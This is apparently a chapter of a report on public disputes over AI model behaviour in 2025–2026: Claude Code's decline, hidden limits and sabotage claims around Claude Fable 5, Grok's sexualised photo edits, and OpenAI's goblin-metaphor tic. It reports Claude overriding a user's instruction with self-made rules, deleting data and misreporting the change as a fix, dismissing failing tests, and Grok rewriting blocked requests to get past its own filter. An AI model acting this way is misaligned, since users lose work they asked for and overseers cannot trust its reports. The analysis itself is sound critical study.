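Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and copied his reply to Hacker News under the name bcherny. He thanked the complainants for their care but disputed their explanation. He wrote that the setting that hid Claude's reasoning was a "UI-only change" and did not affect the reasoning itself. With that setting on, the logs on a user's computer no longer contained the reasoning, so when Claude analysed those logs, it might have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had not taken place.

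This objection is sound for March, though the analysis tried to address it. Each block of reasoning has a signature, a string of characters that stays in the log after the reasoning text is gone. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length closely tracked reasoning length (a correlation of 0.971). From the signatures, the analysis estimated that reasoning had shrunk from about 2,200 characters per block to about 600 by mid-March. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that this correlation still held once the reasoning was hidden.

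But the objection cannot explain the earlier decline. According to the analysis, reasoning had already fallen by about two-thirds, to roughly 720 characters, by late February, when the logs still contained the full reasoning text. The number of files read per edit never depended on that text.

Cherny did not deny the February fall. He named two changes that "would have impacted this". On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had turned on adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think instead of giving it a fixed allowance. On 3 March it had made medium effort the default, which Cherny called a sweet spot for most users. The effort change came too late to affect February, so of the two, only adaptive thinking could explain the fall. Cherny told users who wanted the model to think more how to raise the effort or turn adaptive thinking off, and asked those who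 still had trouble to send in their sessions.

Some already had. One programmer complained of rushed work "even on high effort", and Cherny asked him for examples. Another user posted the identifiers of five sessions. The postmortem appeared a little over two weeks later:

| Claim in the analysis | Cherny's reply | Anthropic's postmortem |
|---|---|---|
| Quality fell as Anthropic hid Claude's reasoning | Denied, since the change affected only the display | Mentions a display change only because it had masked the reasoning bug |
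| Claude was reasoning much less by late February | Partly accepted, with adaptive thinking as a likely cause | No explanation; the earliest change listed is from 4 March |
| Claude was doing worse work in March | Defended medium effort as right for most users | Confirmed, with medium effort as one cause |
| Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high | No direct answer | Denied in general terms |

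Users were therefore right that Claude Code had got worse in March, and Anthropic withdrew the change that Cherny had defended. The reasoning bug began six days before the logs in the analysis end, so it can explain only the last part of the decline. None of the decline can be due to the word limits, which came two weeks after the report.

### The unexplained decline in February

Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression*, a commentary on the dispute, suggests that adaptive thinking sometimes gave far too little reasoning to a step that needed it. It also calls the theory about hidden reasoning overstated. Insufficient reasoning under adaptive thinking would fit the dates, but so would a difference between Opus 4.6 and the model before it, or a change in the work that Vanik was giving Claude.

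Testing with and without adaptive thinking could have distinguished between these explanations fairly easily, because Claude Code had a setting that switched it off. Neither the analysis nor the postmortem contains such a test. In Vanik's favor, he later said he had still got shallow work with adaptive thinking off and effort set to maximum, but he gave no figures.

A few people who weren't using Claude Code also complained. In the thread under bcherny's reply, one programmer wrote that Claude had become unusable in the past month with a different harness. The programmer said this harness had barely changed since December and concluded that it was not to blame. Another had noticed the same habits when using Claude through GitHub's Copilot. Anthropic maintains that its API was unaffected. These people may have been influenced by other complaints, or they may have noticed something that the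 postmortem left out. Gao and colleagues' test could have helped settle this for anyone who had saved enough earlier replies.

### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Many users believed that Anthropic was weakening Claude to save computing power, and they had some reason to suspect it. Nolan reported a series of outages, stricter usage limits at busy times, and a surge of new customers. She also mentioned an internal memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing capacity a "strategic misstep", though OpenAI, as a rival, had an incentive to say so. In May, Orosz (2026) asked in *The Pulse* whether capacity shortages had made Anthropic hostile to developers.

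On Hacker News, the analyst went further, writing that Anthropic had made Claude's thinking vary with demand, hidden the thinking so that no one would notice, and run it at about a tenth of its former depth for a month. His data don't support this well. The analysis estimated that depth fell by about three-quarters, not nine-tenths. If Anthropic had been rationing by load, reasoning should have been shortest at busy times, but after the change it was 17.7% shorter outside working hours than during them. The analysis singles out 5 pm Pacific time as the worst hour, though its table has lower figures for 7 pm and 9 pm. Some hour would be lowest even without rationing, and the length of Claude's reasoning also depends on the task.

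Anthropic has denied the charge several times. In September 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". A spokesperson gave a similar answer in April 2026, and the second postmortem states that "We never intentionally degrade our models". On X, Anthropic's developer account added, "The models themselves didn't regress," according to Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*

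Even if all of this is true, users may still have a fair complaint. Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, knowing from its tests that results would be slightly worse, because it judged that faster answers were worth it. The model was the same, and anyone who found the setting could undo the change, so "we never degrade our models" is accurate in a narrow sense. But customers buy Claude Code as a whole, and Anthropic's decision made it less capable by default. Medium effort also uses less of Anthropic's computing power. The company gave long waits and users' own limits as its reasons, and no outsider has shown that saving capacity was the real one.

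By then some customers had little patience for the distinction. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Anthropic reset everyone's usage limits on the day it published the postmortem.

### Is declining quality misbehaviour?

A less thorough answer breaks no obvious rule. Anthropic never promised that Claude would read a fixed number of files per edit, and a developer has to balance speed, cost and quality. If every change in that balance counted as misbehaviour, so would most software updates. The complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 had the same problem.

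Some users described worse behaviour. Claude broke the detailed rules Vanik had written for his projects, although they were in the text it received, and it stopped with the work unfinished. It also dismissed failing tests as problems that its changes had not caused, and another programmer on Hacker News complained that it did so even when they had. Ignoring an explicit instruction and giving a false account of one's own work would be faults under any published standard for model behaviour, however clever the model was. The damage can also outlast the conversation, because Claude Code changes files that other people rely on. Fortune mentions cybersecurity professionals who warned that the code had become dangerously poor.

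A useful question is therefore what users had been told to expect. Medium effort was a disclosed setting that users could change, and most people would call it a bad decision, not misbehaviour. The reasoning bug contradicted Anthropic's design, and nobody affected could have known about it. In August 2025, some users who had paid for Sonnet 4 got answers from servers meant for something else, and they could not have known either.

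### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, less than two months after writing that it never intentionally degraded its models, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards meant to make it less effective at developing advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Breunig 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic might alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small extra layer of training to make the answers worse.

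Press reports differ on how people found out. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that researchers noticed odd behaviour and that the documentation did not disclose the restriction, but the passage in the system card contradicts the second claim. The proof came from the developer's own document, and it is hard to see how users could have proved the restriction from the answers alone, because a deliberately weakened answer looks just like an ordinary mistake.

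The covert approach drew fierce criticism, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*). Within days Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff", nearly the same words it had used about medium effort. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the restriction, saying it was needed to stop foreign adversaries from getting ahead in AI. It also said that most coding and machine-learning work had been unaffected.

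After June, a user who got a bad answer on a machine-learning problem had a documented reason to wonder whether it was bad on purpose. Anthropic could still argue that limiting one sensitive use is different from cutting quality to save money, which it had denied doing in April.

### Claims of sabotage, November 2026

That suspicion returned in November, after the release of Fable 5.2. Anthropic had announced that, during training, it had limited the model's skill at certain kinds of AI research to about the level of Opus 5.5. Developers began to post that Claude was secretly sabotaging their projects. According to *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report by Soha, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also had a contract with Anthropic, claimed that Claude would try to ruin AI research at every stage, and that when challenged it admitted to "a mistake" without explaining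 further.

Breunig argued that such admissions prove nothing. A chatbot nearly always apologises when a user accuses it, even if its original choice was right, so questioning it after a frustrating session is a poor way to find a fault.

Another developer, known as Astropulse, posted pictures to support his claim. A pixel-art model that Claude had helped him build was still producing broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. The pictures come from a single attempt with each assistant, and a poor design choice early on could produce the same gap without any intent to harm.

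The most detailed evidence came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out his timeline, which an engineer compiled from Claude's work logs and the company's Slack messages and code history. On 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude to keep every preference members had listed about looks, unless doing so hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Half an hour after that, another helper added skin tone.

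Two days later Claude told the engineer that preferences about skin tone would stay. A reviewing agent then recommended that a human decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted those preferences anyway, and Claude reported the change as a repair. On 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included. According to Keeper, about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Someone who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well.

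If the logs are genuine and complete, they show Claude disregarding an instruction and then misreporting what it had done, which is far more than a screenshot could show. The logs are weaker evidence of sabotage. Kozloski found the problem by asking Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question, and Neon also summarised the timeline that he published. He redacted the four exhibits. The rule also discarded preferences about freckles and other features that the system did not track, which looks more like clumsy programming than sabotage.

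Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work, but admitted that the company had degraded answers about AI research during the first two days after Fable 5's launch. He described the new complaints as overcaution, in which Claude keeps following rules it has made up for itself during a long task. He said Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in models without the special training limits, such as Opus 5.5. Keeper's record fits that account in one respect, since the code change that removed the preferences lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author. Soha's report of his statements gives no figure for how often this happens.

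## Grok's sexualised edits of real people's photographs, 2025–2026

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes of girls, so that they appeared in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok made the edits and posted them publicly in the same threads. The users who made the requests got what they wanted, and the complaints came largely from the people in the photographs, many of whom had never asked Grok for anything.

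This case left more public evidence than any other in the period, because the request, the picture and the time of posting were all on X. Even so, the company that owned both X and Grok took more than two weeks to block the edits on X, and in November 2026 it was still blaming users.

### From the first edits to the block

xAI had allowed some sexual content since August 2025, when it added a "Spicy Mode" for adult subscribers to its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. The Arizona Daily Star reported that, according to the AI-detection company Copyleaks, the trend on X began with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising. Other people then made similar requests about women who had not agreed to it. On 29 December X gave its users a feature for altering photos, according to a report carried by Newswav.

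On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in interest to that post. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The new feature had launched only two days before Musk's post, so the post may not explain the whole increase.

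Women began to find altered pictures of themselves in the replies to their own posts. Samantha Smith, who survived sexual abuse as a girl, reproduced the fault with a photo of herself from those years. She gave it to Grok to see if it would refuse, and Grok made the edit, according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

The table lists the outside pressure alongside the company's actions. Most of the dates come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

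| Date | Outside pressure | What X, xAI or Musk did |
|---|---|---|
| 28–31 December | Users and victims document the edits | Launched the editing feature; Musk posted his own picture |
| 2–3 January | France opens an investigation | X and Musk warned users who made illegal content |
| 5–7 January | Researchers publish the first large counts | X's head of product announced record engagement, without mentioning the images |
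| 8–9 January | European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 | Limited image generation on X to paying users |
| 12–14 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, opens an investigation, as does California; Malaysia and Indonesia have blocked Grok | Blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes |
| 22–26 January | Researchers publish the largest counts; the Commission opens formal proceedings; 35 US state attorneys general write to xAI | |

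Sources differ by a day on the dates of both restrictions, probably because of time zones. People could still make the images after the first restriction. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of them before it and virtually all of them afterwards. The second restriction worked better. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis, but still put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

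### The apology that Grok wrote on request

On 1 January a post on Grok's account expressed deep regret for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, which Grok had posted on 28 December. The post called the picture "a failure in safeguards" and claimed that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) names Reuters, Newsweek, the Daily Beast and CNBC among the outlets whose headlines said that Grok had apologised and was fixing its guardrails. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* (2026) called the post a "formal apology".

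But a user had asked Grok to write the apology, and xAI had published nothing, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. Within a day Grok had also posted the opposite message, saying that critics were upset about mere pixels and should perhaps log off. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, found further up the thread that a user had requested "a defiant non-apology". Grok's tone changed from remorse to contempt when the request changed, so the tone of either post didn't show what xAI thought.

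The apology also made factual claims. Anyone could check that the picture existed, but Grok had no information about whether safeguards had failed or whether xAI was reviewing anything, just as it had none in May 2025 about why someone had changed its prompt. The company's real position emerged on Saturday 3 January, when X's safety account threatened to suspend people who prompted Grok to make illegal content but neither apologised for Grok nor announced a fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Musk wrote the same day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

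The reporters' mistake was somewhat understandable, because xAI had issued its genuine apology for the antisemitic posts of July 2025 from the same account. In November 2026 Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026) still credited X with admitting failures in its safeguards on 2 January, although the admission was almost certainly more text from the chatbot.

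### From examples to rates

Grok's pictures were public, so researchers could collect thousands of them, without singling out the shocking ones, and calculate what share were sexualised. In April 2025, by contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could sample what ChatGPT told its users.

AI Forensics published the first large count on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users and posted between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud used a Google model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Bouchaud warned that the collection was not exhaustive and limited the findings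 to the images in it.

He also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of these the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Of the large counts, this one came closest to measuring consent, but it covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for images. AI Forensics' later brief wrongly describes all of them as requests for images.

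Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that she counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Other leading sites for such content averaged 79 an hour, according to TechSpot. The newsletter Indicator then misreported her figure as 6,700 a day, understating it by a factor of 24.

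Conger and colleagues got the total number of images, 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women. They applied that share to the total to get an estimate of 1.8 million.

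The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, published its estimate on the same day, 22 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The Center classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million. It identified 101 as sexualised images of likely children, which scales up to about 23,000.

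| Count | What it included | Share of Grok's images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% | No total |
| Oh | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | Not given | About 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 11,400 |

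The last two hourly averages are the totals divided by the hours covered. The four groups used different methods and definitions, but their averages differed by less than a factor of two, which is close agreement given that the company had published no figures.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Sampling error has little effect on the Center's main figure, because with 20,000 random images it is under one percentage point, or about 30,000 images either way. It matters more for the estimate of images of children, which rests on 101 pictures. That count is compatible with a true total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

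Classifier errors are a bigger worry. Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of real cases the model found. In a category that covers about two-thirds of the images, false positives and missed cases roughly cancel out, but in a rare category false positives can outnumber real cases. Wrongly flagging only 1% of the other images as sexualised pictures of children would have added about 200 false cases to 101 real ones. The Center therefore checked every image of a child by hand, which removes false positives but cannot recover children the model missed.

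The definition of "sexualised" affects the result more than any of this. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear, so its estimate of three million includes pictures that the person shown might not mind. An image alone does not show whether its subject agreed, so the estimate cannot measure how many images were non-consensual. It does not measure how many were illegal either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, turned the estimate into "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample does not support that much certainty about the number or the legal category. Bouchaud's figure of 2% for people who looked 18 or younger is also easy to misread, because it includes children in any clothing. It amounts to about 400 images, and in a manual check he found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

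These figures cover only what Grok posted on X. They exclude images made privately in the app and requests that Grok refused, so nobody outside the company knows how often requests succeeded.

Outsiders could do this work without X's help because the posts were visible. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the platform. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending when the Center published its count.

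### Model, safeguards or product decision

Grok's users received exactly the edits they had asked for, unlike the Gemini users who got unrequested images of Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Grok's image model had therefore not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and the dispute is over why the system fulfilled the requests.

The company blames malicious users for getting around its protections. In January Musk attributed anything unexpected to "adversarial hacking" of prompts and said that xAI fixed such bugs immediately. In November X wrote that the people responsible had broken its terms and been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

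For the edits on X, the public record from the first weeks contradicts the company's account. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, with no workaround needed. The account fits later events better. By June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, users of Grok's own tool were avoiding explicit words to get past its filters. X's November statement was also about Grok Imagine and "explicit" images, a narrower subject than the edits that had caused the outcry.

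Musk's best-known denial was narrow in the same way. He wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, citing The Washington Post, notes that Grok typically refused nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes. Musk's statement could therefore be true even if every count were right. xAI had set Grok's safeguard to restrict nudity, whether or not the person in the picture had agreed.

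xAI's written rules point the same way. Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* summarises an Ars Technica report on the instructions that xAI had published for Grok. They forbade help with material that sexually exploited children, as a rule that overrode all others. They also told Grok to "assume good intent" and explained that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. A rule against assuming the worst is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions. It is much riskier for one that edits strangers' photographs, because the person who might be harmed is not in the conversation to object.

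Virginia and Oregon made the most serious charge in parallel suits on 23 November 2026, alleging that xAI weakened the safeguards to win customers. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports Virginia's allegations that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine, that the safety team consisted of two or three people, and that X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose by 18% in a day when it restricted editing to subscribers. No court has tested these claims. Vergnolle similarly concludes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built".

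The fall in the share of such images is better evidence than any of these statements. Around half of Grok's images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13–14 January the share was below 10%. The restriction to paying users changed who was requesting images, which may explain some of the fall, but its speed suggests that xAI could have prevented most of the edits as soon as it chose to. Establishing whether anyone at xAI foresaw the edits in December would require its internal documents. The company plainly knew about them from 3 January, when X's safety account responded, yet they remained available for more than a week afterwards, at first to everyone and then only to subscribers.

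### What the regulators have to decide

The authorities already accepted that the pictures existed. When the European Commission opened its case on 26 January, it stated that the risks "seem to have materialised". The Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and the Commission was investigating whether X had done so before adding Grok's functions (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). Screenshots and counts of the pictures cannot settle that question, which depends on what X wrote down beforehand. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

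The investigations moved slowly. Ofcom announced on 14 October that it had used its legal powers to gather extensive information on how X assessed risk, handled user reports and moderated content. It would next decide whether X had complied. If it had reasonable grounds to believe X had not, it would issue a provisional view, and X could respond before any final decision. The Commission's case was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The action plan that the Commission had accepted from X in July belonged to an older case about other matters.

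In the United States, most public authorities relied on consumer protection law, under which the company's own promises are part of the evidence. Baltimore sued on 24 March, alleging that xAI had promoted Grok as safe (Insurance Journal, *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’*, 2026). Virginia similarly relies on the written promises of "zero tolerance". Victims have also sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who argued that X had created a public nuisance (Feiner, *Grok undressed the mother of one of Elon Musk’s kids*, 2026).

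Three Tennessee teenagers suing xAI have to show that the separate app their abuser used relied on xAI's model, because he used neither Grok nor X (OPB's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026)). KQED reports that in another proposed class action, in California, xAI asked the judge over the summer to pause the case and move it to Texas.

### What changed xAI's conduct

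The two biggest counts were published on 22 January, eight days after the second restriction, so they cannot have caused either one. They did help the authorities, and Virginia's complaint cites the Center's figures. The smaller counts of 5–7 January came just before the restriction to paying users, but so did the Commission's order to preserve documents, so the timing does not show which, if either, led to it.

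Victims' accounts alone had little visible effect on the company. During the first week, when they were almost the only evidence, Musk laughed at the altered pictures and X threatened its users. But the accounts prompted French lawmakers to take the matter to the authorities, who opened an investigation on 2 January, and Ofcom has described its own inquiry as a response to "concerning reports".

Legal pressure best fits the sequence of events. Within three days, two countries were blocking Grok and both Britain and California were investigating, and X then blocked the edits it had been selling to subscribers. Bad publicity was growing at the same time, so the timing alone does not show why X acted. Later changes are better evidence because they differed by country. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Ofcom disclosed in October that the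 company had stopped people in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography in the standalone Grok app. Because the embarrassment over Grok was worldwide and Ofcom's powers cover only Britain, legal pressure better explains a restriction on British users.

Those limits apply to pornography in general, not only to edits of real people. Shortly before Virginia sued in November, its investigators used a test account and found that Grok would still sexualise ordinary photos of real people without asking about consent. They also found that when a filter blocked one request, Grok wrote them another that got through.

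## ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, 2025–2026

Around November 2025, ChatGPT began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors about unrelated subjects. The habit was harmless, and some people liked it. Yet OpenAI explained it in more detail than it had explained GPT-4o's flattery, using counts from both live traffic and training. OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026) on 29 April, more than five months after it first measured the habit.

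### What a word count could settle

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. The company started checking the model for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. The check showed that since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

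Overfamiliarity is hard to establish because people disagree about what counts as too familiar. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the March 2026 announcement of a later model, listed tone among the "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". Measuring overfamiliarity requires a definition and a person or model to apply it, as researchers who study sycophancy have found. Counting a word requires neither, because software can search every reply for "goblin" before and after a release, and anyone who repeats the search will get the same number.

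Such a count also picks up changes that no single user could see. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in 2,000 contained the word before GPT-5.1. A rise of 175% would make it 2.75 in 2,000. Someone who read 20 replies a day would see the word every 36 days instead of every 100, and might never notice the change. With a billion replies a day, OpenAI would see the daily total rise from 500,000 to 1,375,000.

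OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders know how much the habit grew but not how common it was. Comparisons of live traffic also depend on what people were asking about, so a popular new fantasy game could raise the count with no change in the model. Most importantly, the check did not resolve the complaint that had prompted it, which was that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI confirmed that goblin metaphors had increased, but it did not say in its account whether the model was overfamiliar or why.

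### The trail to the Nerdy personality

After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, both OpenAI and its users saw a bigger jump. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that some people complained online that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had picked "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT then offered. Its system prompt told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published contain no instruction to mention goblins.

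The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI argued that the goblins would have been spread more evenly if they had simply reflected an internet trend. That is reasonable, but the figure has other possible explanations. The Nerdy prompt might have produced the goblins without any training effect. People who choose a nerdy style may also ask more often about games that feature goblins.

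To examine the second possibility, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Because each comparison held the task constant, differences in what users ask cannot explain the result.

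The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the bonus for a goblin was. OpenAI did not state how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets. A search through many reward signals will eventually turn up one that looks suspicious by chance, but here the traffic data had pointed to the Nerdy personality before the audit began, so the same personality would have had to stand out by chance twice.

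OpenAI did not explain why the signal favored creatures. The reason may simply be that a goblin metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

This explanation covers only users who had chosen Nerdy, but a third of the goblin mentions came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had gone from 2 to 6 per hundred replies, mentions without it might have gone from 2 to 6 per ten thousand.

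OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But training adjusts internal numbers that the model uses in every conversation, so making "goblin" more likely after one prompt often makes it somewhat more likely after others. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit "emerged through transfer from Nerdy personality training".

It also described a loop that could strengthen the habit from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's replies as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If rewarded replies that mention goblins are among the examples, the model learns to mention goblins more often, and some of its new replies may become examples in turn. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many entries with "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most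 mentions of frogs were relevant.

OpenAI measured some parts of this explanation and inferred others:

| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI gave | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words became more common | Counts in live traffic | Measured |
| They were concentrated in Nerdy responses | Counts by personality | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favoured them | Scores for replies to the same tasks | Measured, though OpenAI did not publish the size of the effect |
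| That reward also spread them to other responses | A parallel rise with and without the prompt | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| Reused replies reinforced the habit | Many examples in GPT-5.5's data | Presence measured, effect inferred |

Transfer would produce a parallel rise, but so would anything else in training that favoured creatures everywhere. OpenAI could have settled the question by training the same model without the Nerdy reward and counting mentions of creatures again, but it reported no such test. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* nevertheless stated as fact that a feedback loop had spread the habit, whereas OpenAI had written only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded tic.

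It is also unclear whether the reward started the habit or strengthened an existing one. OpenAI conceded that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo wrote that some users had noticed it for at least a year, going back to the spring of 2025. OpenAI did not say when it began to reward the Nerdy style.

Later events are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. They would have fallen whatever the cause, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of them. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but by then it had started training GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

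### Why November raised no alarm

OpenAI wrote that the prevalence of goblins in November "did not look especially alarming". The rate had risen 175%, but from a very low level, so it was still low, and one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. Developers usually find a fault when a test score falls or a training metric suddenly changes, either of which can be traced to a specific change, but neither happened here. No published rule forbade stray metaphors, and no test checked for them.

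The habit of using goblin metaphors reached another generation of models. An audit of the rewards in November might have prevented this, but OpenAI has not said when GPT-5.5's training began.

OpenAI's own staff supplied much of the evidence. In November, users complained, and a safety researcher suggested the word that made it possible to measure part of their complaint by counting. OpenAI wrote that the goblins were funny until the growing number of employee reports became "concerning", and it reproduced an exchange between its chief scientist and GPT-5.5. When staff began testing that model in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins.

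These reports were as anecdotal as anything on Reddit. But an employee can ask for a search of the logs and get it, whereas a user can only describe what happened and hope someone at the company looks. Still, employees can't reliably replace users as a source of reports. Anthropic's staff missed the reasoning bug in Claude Code partly because they were running different versions of it, and OpenAI overruled its own testers before the GPT-4o update. The goblin reports were easier to act on than those testers' sense that something was slightly off, because anyone could search for goblins.

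### The ban in the Codex prompt

OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, its command-line programming agent, on GitHub. In late April 2026 that code included the instructions for GPT-5.5. One line read, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026). Instructions for earlier models in the same file did not contain it.

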